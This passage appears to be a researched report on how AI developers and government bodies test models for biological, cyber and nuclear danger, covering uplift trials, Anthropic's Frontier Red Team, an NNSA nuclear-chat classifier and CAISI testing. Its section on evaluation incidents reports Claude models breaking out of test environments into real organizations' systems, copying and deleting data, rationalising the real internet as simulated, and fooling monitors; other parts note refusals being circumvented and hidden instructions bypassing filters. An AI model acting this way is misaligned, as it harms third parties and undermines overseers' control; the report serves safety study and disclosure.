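Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. The model scored 0.83 in one automated virology test, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 in another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 did.

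Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The protections included automated filters that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information, and security meant to stop sophisticated criminals, though not governments, from stealing the model. Anthropic's policy required them unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In OpenAI's 2024 study, by contrast, an uncertain result had counted in the model's favour.

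Anthropic could be cautious because it had the protections ready. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them in anticipation of more capable models, while its best model still did not require them.

OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology. ChatGPT agent, released in July, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. It could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said the High designation was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

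To catch misuse, OpenAI combined automated detection with human reviewers, who could suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, notify the police. It also hired expert red teamers to try to get past all its defences in sequence.

Experiments with people were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* lists one trial at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list evidently excludes OpenAI's GPT-4 study from 18 months earlier.

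### From written plans to the laboratory

All of these tests ended with a written answer, and a person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and cannot be learned by reading. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people struggle to put into words, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) put the question to the companies a few weeks after Anthropic's decision. If the sceptics are right, a model could score very well on written tests without helping anyone overcome the hardest obstacle, the lack of laboratory skill.

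Anthropic had some evidence of its own from a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which suggested to the company that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many had thought. The pilot was too small and its procedures too easy to support firm conclusions, and Anthropic helped pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

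The research group Active Site ran that trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Earlier laboratory trials, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants or fewer. In this one, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The tasks used harmless materials and resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

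Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they did not need. Assessors who did not know which participants had used a model then evaluated the samples.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models clearly did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial is much weaker evidence on whether they helped somewhat. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

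The model group tended to do better on less demanding measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that models make success less likely.

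Written and computer-based tests have produced much larger effects than laboratory tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (range 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that range is almost exactly the top of the laboratory study's range. The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the sceptics' claim that such tests exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

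The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also ran a written test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those using the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group did, making the model group 2.7 times as likely to succeed. AISI tested only some of the instructions in a laboratory, to check its scoring.

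The Active Site trial left open whether the novices failed because they lacked practical skill or because they were given poor advice. In the model group, the researchers recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials for a DNA assembly task, but only 12 of the group completed it. That 21% success rate made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41% (12 of 29), about twice the original rate. The models often gave bad advice, including on steps that needed only a computer.

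The 41% is probably a little too high, since people who got that far may have been more capable than the rest. Still, it weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, because better models will remove the obstacle of bad advice, even if they might not overcome a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

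The participants did not get as much help from the models as they could have. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A terrorist with months to practise might learn to use a model better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Companies cannot easily run a trial like this before each release. One co-author, writing for METR (2026), said the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. The co-author also thinks a company should have safeguards working before a trial shows that it needs them. This plan assumes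 that the company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. The plan also would not cover a team of experts trying to design something new, which would take a much harder experiment to study.

The trial has at least helped with a problem OpenAI ran into in 2024, which was how to decide how large an uplift would matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is only informed opinion, but the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

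Some companies still rely on small written trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, that one participant's score was a significant outlier, and that the exercise did not measure laboratory skill. It still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Almost three years earlier, Marcus had warned against drawing that inference from a small sample. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

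## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic began testing its Claude models for biological risk early in 2023, months before OpenAI announced Preparedness. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the first project, in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get dangerous information out of a model. That is about four weeks of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's outside specialists had spent more total time on GPT-4, but they covered many subjects rather than biological risk alone.

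The experts started with a threat model, working out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and consistent an AI model would need to be. Consistency matters because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information in a row. A model that gets each step right nine times out of ten has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten steps right, if its errors are independent. The experts then learned to get around the model's refusals, using a secure connection without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. The company also developed quantitative tests of what the model could do.

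The model seldom gave expert-level answers in most of the areas tested, but it often did in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without protections would probably help an attacker only a little more than the internet did, but that the danger could become real within two or three years. It switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections 22 months later, still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. The forecast was therefore about right on when the company would have to act, but it is less clear whether it was right about the danger.

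Anthropic also reported that changes to training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology, and that automated filters made it harder to collect the chain of expert information an attacker would need. It published no scores because it considered the details too sensitive, so outsiders could not check how much either measure helped.

Anthropic announced that it was building up a team to do the same for other dangers. It wanted "mission-driven technical researchers" and pointed to existing expertise in national security circles. Three months later, OpenAI advertised for its own threat researcher.

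Logan Graham has run the team since November 2022, before the biology project started, according to a CV for a congressional hearing in December 2025 (Graham, 2025). Graham has an Oxford doctorate in machine learning and spent two years as a special adviser to the British prime minister, working on AI, research funding and technology security. In that role, Graham briefed ministers and generals and oversaw national strategies on biosecurity and on AI in defence. This work did not include the hands-on threat prevention that OpenAI required of its threat researcher.

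The team is small for the number of dangers it has covered. Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reported that it had grown to 11 people by December 2024. A year later, Graham's CV listed 15 researchers, plus dozens of outside contractors.

### A technical team in a policy department

Heaton (2025), an engineer on the team, described it in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* as a technical team that belonged to both the policy and the research organizations. Heaton was recruiting for two kinds of work, which resemble OpenAI's two vacancies of 2023. Engineers would build the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy called for and the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to run them in. Small groups of researchers on autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity would model threats, design tests, predict when dangerous abilities might appear, and build safe demonstrations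 of those abilities for experts and officials.

By 2026, Anthropic was telling applicants only that the team was part of its Policy organization. That March, Anthropic also moved it into the new Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark, with teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. The Decoder put the combined staff at around 30. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how the Institute and the Policy organization fit together. A separate Public Policy team, with its own head, promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls, so the red team is at least formally separate from the lobbying.

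This placement mainly affects whom the team has to convince. A safety researcher in a research department mostly writes for colleagues who can change the model, while the red team also writes for people who will never work on the model and may not know how it works. When Anthropic advertised for a team lead around the start of 2025, it required high-level experience working with "policy principals and the national security community", but listed a technical background such as a doctorate as only "nice to have". On the team's blog, Anthropic names policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers as the intended readers.

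This helps to explain some otherwise odd projects. The team let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and tested how much it helped staff to operate a robot dog. These projects gave people without technical training a concrete idea of what it means for a model to act by itself, though neither measured a route to mass casualties. In another study, the team and its colleagues tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, using contracts that thieves had robbed. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 found flaws worth a total of $4.6 million in contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about the robberies. A legislator can understand that number much more easily than a benchmark score.

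Demonstrations are weak evidence in some respects, though, because they show that a model can do something at least once, under conditions the demonstrator chose, and have no threshold to pass or fail. A company that sells the model and wants certain policies has reasons to choose striking demonstrations. The team has also published failures, reporting that the shop "did not do particularly well" and that Claude often placed in the top quarter of cybersecurity competitions but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems.

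Anthropic's Alignment team has a different purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page says the team works to understand the risks of models and to ensure that future ones remain "helpful, honest, and harmless". It develops training methods and designs the persona that Claude presents to users. The company's *Frontier Red Team* page defines that team's mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". Unlike the Alignment team, whose success would make Claude behave better, the red team could succeed without changing Claude at all, by persuading a government or a software company to prepare in time.

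The same page lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Biosecurity, where the team began, was still one of Heaton's three research areas in early 2025 but is no longer on the list. One possible reason is that the team has a public audience and cyber findings are easier to publish. Researchers can usually describe a software flaw once the company has repaired it, whereas Anthropic still had to withhold the details of its biology work after finding remedies.

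### The 2026 vacancies

Anthropic set out the new focus in two job adverts. In one, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, it predicted that in 2026, models would reach expert or even superhuman level in several areas of cybersecurity. It said the team's goal was to make "the entire world safer" by understanding what advanced AI can do and building defences.

The successful candidate would build tools that find and repair software flaws automatically, design experiments to bring out a model's full cyber abilities, and turn the results into demonstrations for policymakers and the public. In one sample project, AI attackers and defenders would compete in a practice network. In another, the researcher would apply autonomous systems to real security challenges, including bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products.

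Anthropic wanted deep expertise in security, strong programming skills and research experience with AI agents. Experience with government or with offensive work, such as developing exploits, was a bonus. The role in effect combined the jobs of OpenAI's threat researcher and research engineer with some of a policy officer's duties. Few people can do all of this, which may be why the pay runs from $320,000 to $850,000. The top of that range is more than twice what OpenAI offered in 2023. Successful candidates had to move to San Francisco, whereas Heaton had been recruiting in London too.

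The second advert, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, has the same pay range but doesn't require a security background. The engineer would build "model organisms", here meaning autonomous AI systems studied as stand-ins for those an adversary might use, and would train AI agents to detect and defeat them. Other duties include connecting Claude to robots and other hardware.

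Early in 2025, Anthropic told applicants that the team helped determine each model's AI Safety Level, and therefore which protections it needed. In its two 2026 adverts, Anthropic instead told applicants that their work would inform "decisions at the highest levels of the company" and shape public debate. Neither advert mentions safety levels or the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both jobs also involve a fair amount of capability research, because a defensive agent has to be very capable to beat a strong attacker.

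### From school puzzles to Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity quickly became the team's main subject, as its own figures show. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of tests on four model releases. Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of it. On a harder set, Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the problems within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier.

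The high-school problems were public, so Claude might have seen the answers in training. The team wrote new problems to check this and concluded that the improvement was real.

A real attack is much harder than a puzzle with one flaw, because an intruder has to explore a network and move through it. The team worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to build practice networks of about 50 machines. No model could get through them unaided, but with a purpose-built set of software tools, Claude and other models could reproduce an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit-reporting agency. Human experts could therefore supply the ability the models lacked, and Anthropic warned that later models might soon not need such tools.

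The biology results were less clear. Within a year, Claude had gone from doing worse than expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them, but it was still worse than experts at reading scientific figures. Small written trials, like the later one for Opus 4, suggested some uplift for novices, though even the best plan would have failed. Some of the novices were Anthropic employees, who were probably better than most people at getting answers from Claude. Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security, but were getting closer to needing stronger protections.

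It had found that judgement hard to make. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells a TIME investigation, describes five members of the team learning at a conference in February 2025 that a trial suggested the coming model could help terrorists. They spent hours on the data without settling whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. In its progress report a month later, the company wrote that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", because planning tests and protections in advance lets it release models with more confidence. The team's results slowed this release, though the company's claim may hold over several releases. The delay is also some of the best public evidence that a small team without the final say can hold up a product.

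By early 2026, the team had moved from practice systems to software that millions of people use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the team had Claude search the Firefox web browser's code for flaws, then tested whether Claude could work out by itself how to exploit them. OpenAI had treated that second step as the main source of harm in its first framework.

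This line of research led Anthropic to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos models and to launch Project Glasswing, in which it used Claude to find software flaws so that defenders could fix them. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) connects the launch to Graham's account of models that can now hack devices and steal money. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without the usual cyber safeguards, which would interfere with defensive research. Ordinary customers get models such as Claude Fable 5, whose filters block tasks such as writing malicious software.

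The case for restricting a model in this way is that attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so whoever has the better model first has an advantage. But the red team noted in a June 2026 study that much of the damage comes from flaws that are already public and that only some users have fixed. If Glasswing uncovers many more flaws, software makers will publish many more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue about where to look. The benefit therefore depends on hospitals and small businesses installing updates promptly, and Anthropic has little influence over that.

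Anthropic has since offered open-source projects a scanning service that draws on what it learned from Glasswing. The team has also used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries in a few weeks. If the researchers stated a property correctly, proving it rules out a whole class of flaws, including any that a search might miss.

### When the tests reached real organizations

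On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic began checking its own records for anything similar. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. Revell's article on Graham's call for industry-wide safety standards appeared the same day.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious incident, the model copied users' data and deleted records. Anthropic initially reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

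All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) both attribute the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching these runs live.

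Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. If reviewers had checked a random 1% of those 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

The July review was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts missed some from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for the evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found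 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider result is reassuring, but in the same investigation Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the original incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake about an incident that nobody has found yet.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known at the time, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar also asked whether the company could confirm that there had been only three. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which had gone unnoticed for even longer. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic looked for incidents only after a competitor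 had disclosed its own failure. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic also came to blame the models more. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. A model's character matters more in a cyber exercise than in a written test of knowledge because the model takes actions, so the people running the exercise need some confidence in its behaviour as well as a measure of its skill.

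Testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore itself dangerous, and several features that make a cyber evaluation informative also make an accident worse. Testers remove safeguards to see the model's full ability. They make targets realistic, so the model has trouble telling a practice company from a real one. They also run exercises thousands of times and reward persistence. A misconfigured network would have mattered much less in early 2024, when Claude could not solve most high-school problems.

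Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company now applies to itself and asks of outside testers. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than say that there is no access, which may be false. A monitor should watch each run live and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

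Most of this is ordinary security engineering, and Anthropic had plenty of security engineers. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because it expected well-resourced attackers to try to steal Mythos. But the company admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Weapons experts and AI researchers are not trained to notice an open network connection, so a team that tests for dangerous abilities also needs someone whose job is to contain the model.

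The red team cannot do everything it wants to in a sealed environment, because some evaluations need internet access and bug bounties, a sample project in the cyber advert, involve real companies' systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, as saying that safety increasingly depends on what authority AI agents have and which of their actions need approval. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic now plans to work out with each outside evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

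## National laboratories and government testing institutes

An AI company can hire someone who has spent years stopping cyberattacks or growing viruses. Nuclear weapons expertise is harder to use in-house, because a former weapons designer who told colleagues the most important details would be committing a crime. OpenAI argues that, because of this secrecy, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Companies have therefore asked governments to do some of the testing.

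### The problem with nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. An AI model that pieced together a similar design could in principle produce a classified document during an ordinary chat.

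Hiring people with security clearances only partly helps. A clearance means a government trusts someone with secrets, but the holder may still see only what the job requires. The US generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, while AI companies recruit around the world. In a company with only a few cleared employees, those employees could not discuss what they learned with most of the engineers who build the tests and safeguards.

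If Claude confidently answered a question about weapon design, an Anthropic engineer would need a government weapons scientist to judge whether the answer was right, but the scientist might reveal a secret by confirming it. Even the scientist's questions would be sensitive, because they would show what a designer needs to know. By contrast, the specialists who tested GPT-4 could explain to OpenAI which answers were wrong.

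### The NNSA classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, so that the government could question its models. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. In its account of the project, Anthropic does not say how much nuclear knowledge they found in the models.

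NNSA then used what its staff had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it. This step was crucial because people can use warning signs without knowing why they matter, just as a customs officer can watch for a certain machine part without knowing what it does in a bomb.

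Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones. Users' conversations were private and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, so Anthropic used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones for testing, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes based on the agency's comments, and the two repeated the process.

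The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier's perfect record on harmless prompts is less impressive than it looks because the test included only about 80 of them. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of the 300 prompts in the test, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless nuclear conversation in 100 would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

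Anthropic generated the test prompts from NNSA's own examples, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. A high detection rate therefore shows that the classifier learned to apply the agency's list, but not how well it would catch someone trying to hide what they were doing.

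### A small error rate across millions of conversations

Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when almost all conversations are harmless. Suppose that in 20 of ten million conversations with Claude, someone is seriously seeking help with a nuclear weapon. At the rate in Anthropic's test, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 530 would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1%, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 5,300 would be real.

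Actual traffic should produce fewer false alarms than this, because most conversations are about topics like cooking, code or homework and don't resemble the indicators. If only 50,000 of the ten million conversations mention anything nuclear, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those and none of the rest, it would produce 500 false alarms alongside the 19 real cases, few enough for a small team to read them all. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends heavily on its false-positive rate on real traffic, which an artificial test with 80 or so harmless prompts cannot measure.

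Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards, and soon found false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Adding a second stage is the usual way to handle many false alarms, but it can also clear someone who should have been caught.

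The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because they had not written their prompts to suit the classifier. But their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful weapons builder would ask a series of unremarkable questions. Nobody can count the real attempts the classifier has missed, if there have been any, and it did not cover the traffic that Anthropic left unmonitored.

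### Does the classifier prevent anything?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the project achieves much. According to the institute's summary, Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

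One reply is that a model may not need secrets. Phillips had none when he drew up his design in 1976, and a model that has read far more public physics than any student might combine it in ways that a government would want to classify. However, a paper design is still far from a weapon, partly because fissile material is hard to get, as OpenAI has pointed out.

Another reply is that the classifier can be worthwhile even if Claude's answers are useless. Investigators would want to know about someone who keeps asking how to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not the advice is any good. This is a sound argument for monitoring, but it means the classifier's value lies in giving investigators leads rather than in directly stopping a terrorist from building a bomb.

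Khlaaf's criticism is hard to dismiss while the findings from the year of red teaming are not public. If NNSA staff found that Claude knew nothing of value, the classifier is an easy precaution against later models, but it could be very important if they found something alarming. Outsiders cannot tell which they found, and the partnership is difficult to evaluate because of the same secrecy that made it necessary.

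The method may remain useful for longer than the classifier itself. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build something similar with NNSA. The same method of turning secret knowledge into signs that uncleared staff can use could also work for other weapons. It will not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to monitor it.

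### Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest

Apart from secrecy, one reason to work with a national laboratory is that some have equipment and facilities that an AI company would struggle to build. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for NNSA, developed the first atomic bombs and also does biology research. In July 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI.

OpenAI wanted to go beyond its written study from that January and test practical skill. It pointed out that its new model, GPT-4o, could also take in speech and images, so a beginner could show it the laboratory bench through a camera instead of struggling to describe the problem in writing.

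Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work to measure how much GPT-4o improved experts' accuracy and their chances of finishing. But Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first experiment would involve helping someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology, which is a different and more worrying test.

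Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes nonexperts learning, with guidance from AI, to engineer common bacteria to produce insulin and then to purify it. The laboratory concluded that AI can raise novices' skills in complex experiments, for good or ill. It gave no completion rates and did not mention a comparison group working without AI. The trial had ten participants or fewer, so it could hardly have measured the size of the effect anyway. The later and much larger Active Site trial is a better guide.

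Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, so OpenAI had less financial influence over the lab than it has over contractors. The two still collaborated, with OpenAI providing the models and explaining how they worked. The lab's review board approved the use of human subjects.

Anthropic's partnership with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory focused on defence. The laboratory runs a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In summer 2025, its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to speed up adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attacker's methods to find weaknesses. Defenders can then fix a weakness and repeat the attack to see whether the fix worked.

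The researchers built software that turned plain-English instructions into sequences of actions on the plant's network. The Frontier Red Team's earlier work with Carnegie Mellon had also depended on purpose-built tools. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude found another known technique that did the same job.

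The three hours are an estimate from people who know the work well, not a timed comparison of two teams, and Anthropic does not say whether they include the time spent building the software. The saving could still be large even if the estimate is off severalfold. An attacker could save time this way too, but few attackers have a replica of a water plant to practise on. Defenders also gain more from repeating an attack with little effort, since they need to check every repair.

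In both projects, the company supplied a model and the laboratory a place to test it. Los Alamos was trying to measure a danger, and without the missing numbers its main question is unanswered. One demonstration was enough for Pacific Northwest, which was trying to show that something was possible. Neither project set a threshold that would change how a company released a model.

### What government testers get

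National laboratories usually study one danger with one company, while testing institutes look at several companies' models, often before release. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

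Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and do other research with the companies. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that companies test such versions themselves. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

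CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, so it does not need to employ one for every weapon. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the government set up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies. They work on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

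TRAINS could extend what NNSA did with Claude to other subjects and companies. A scientist from a weapons laboratory could question a model in a classified setting, compare its answers with secret knowledge and tell the developer only that there is a problem. The developer would then have to fix a problem it was not allowed to fully understand. NNSA's shareable list was one way around this, but it came after a year of testing.

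Safeguards are easier to discuss because a company can see for itself when someone has got past them. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute access to the filters that protect its models. The testers found several weaknesses, before and after Anthropic deployed the filters. In one type of attack, hidden instructions got harmful material past them. Anthropic says it repaired these flaws and used the findings to strengthen its defences. The company chose which examples to publish, but they are still some of the clearest evidence that government testing has made a product safer.

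The two institutes also test models together. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Reflection later compared with its own. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

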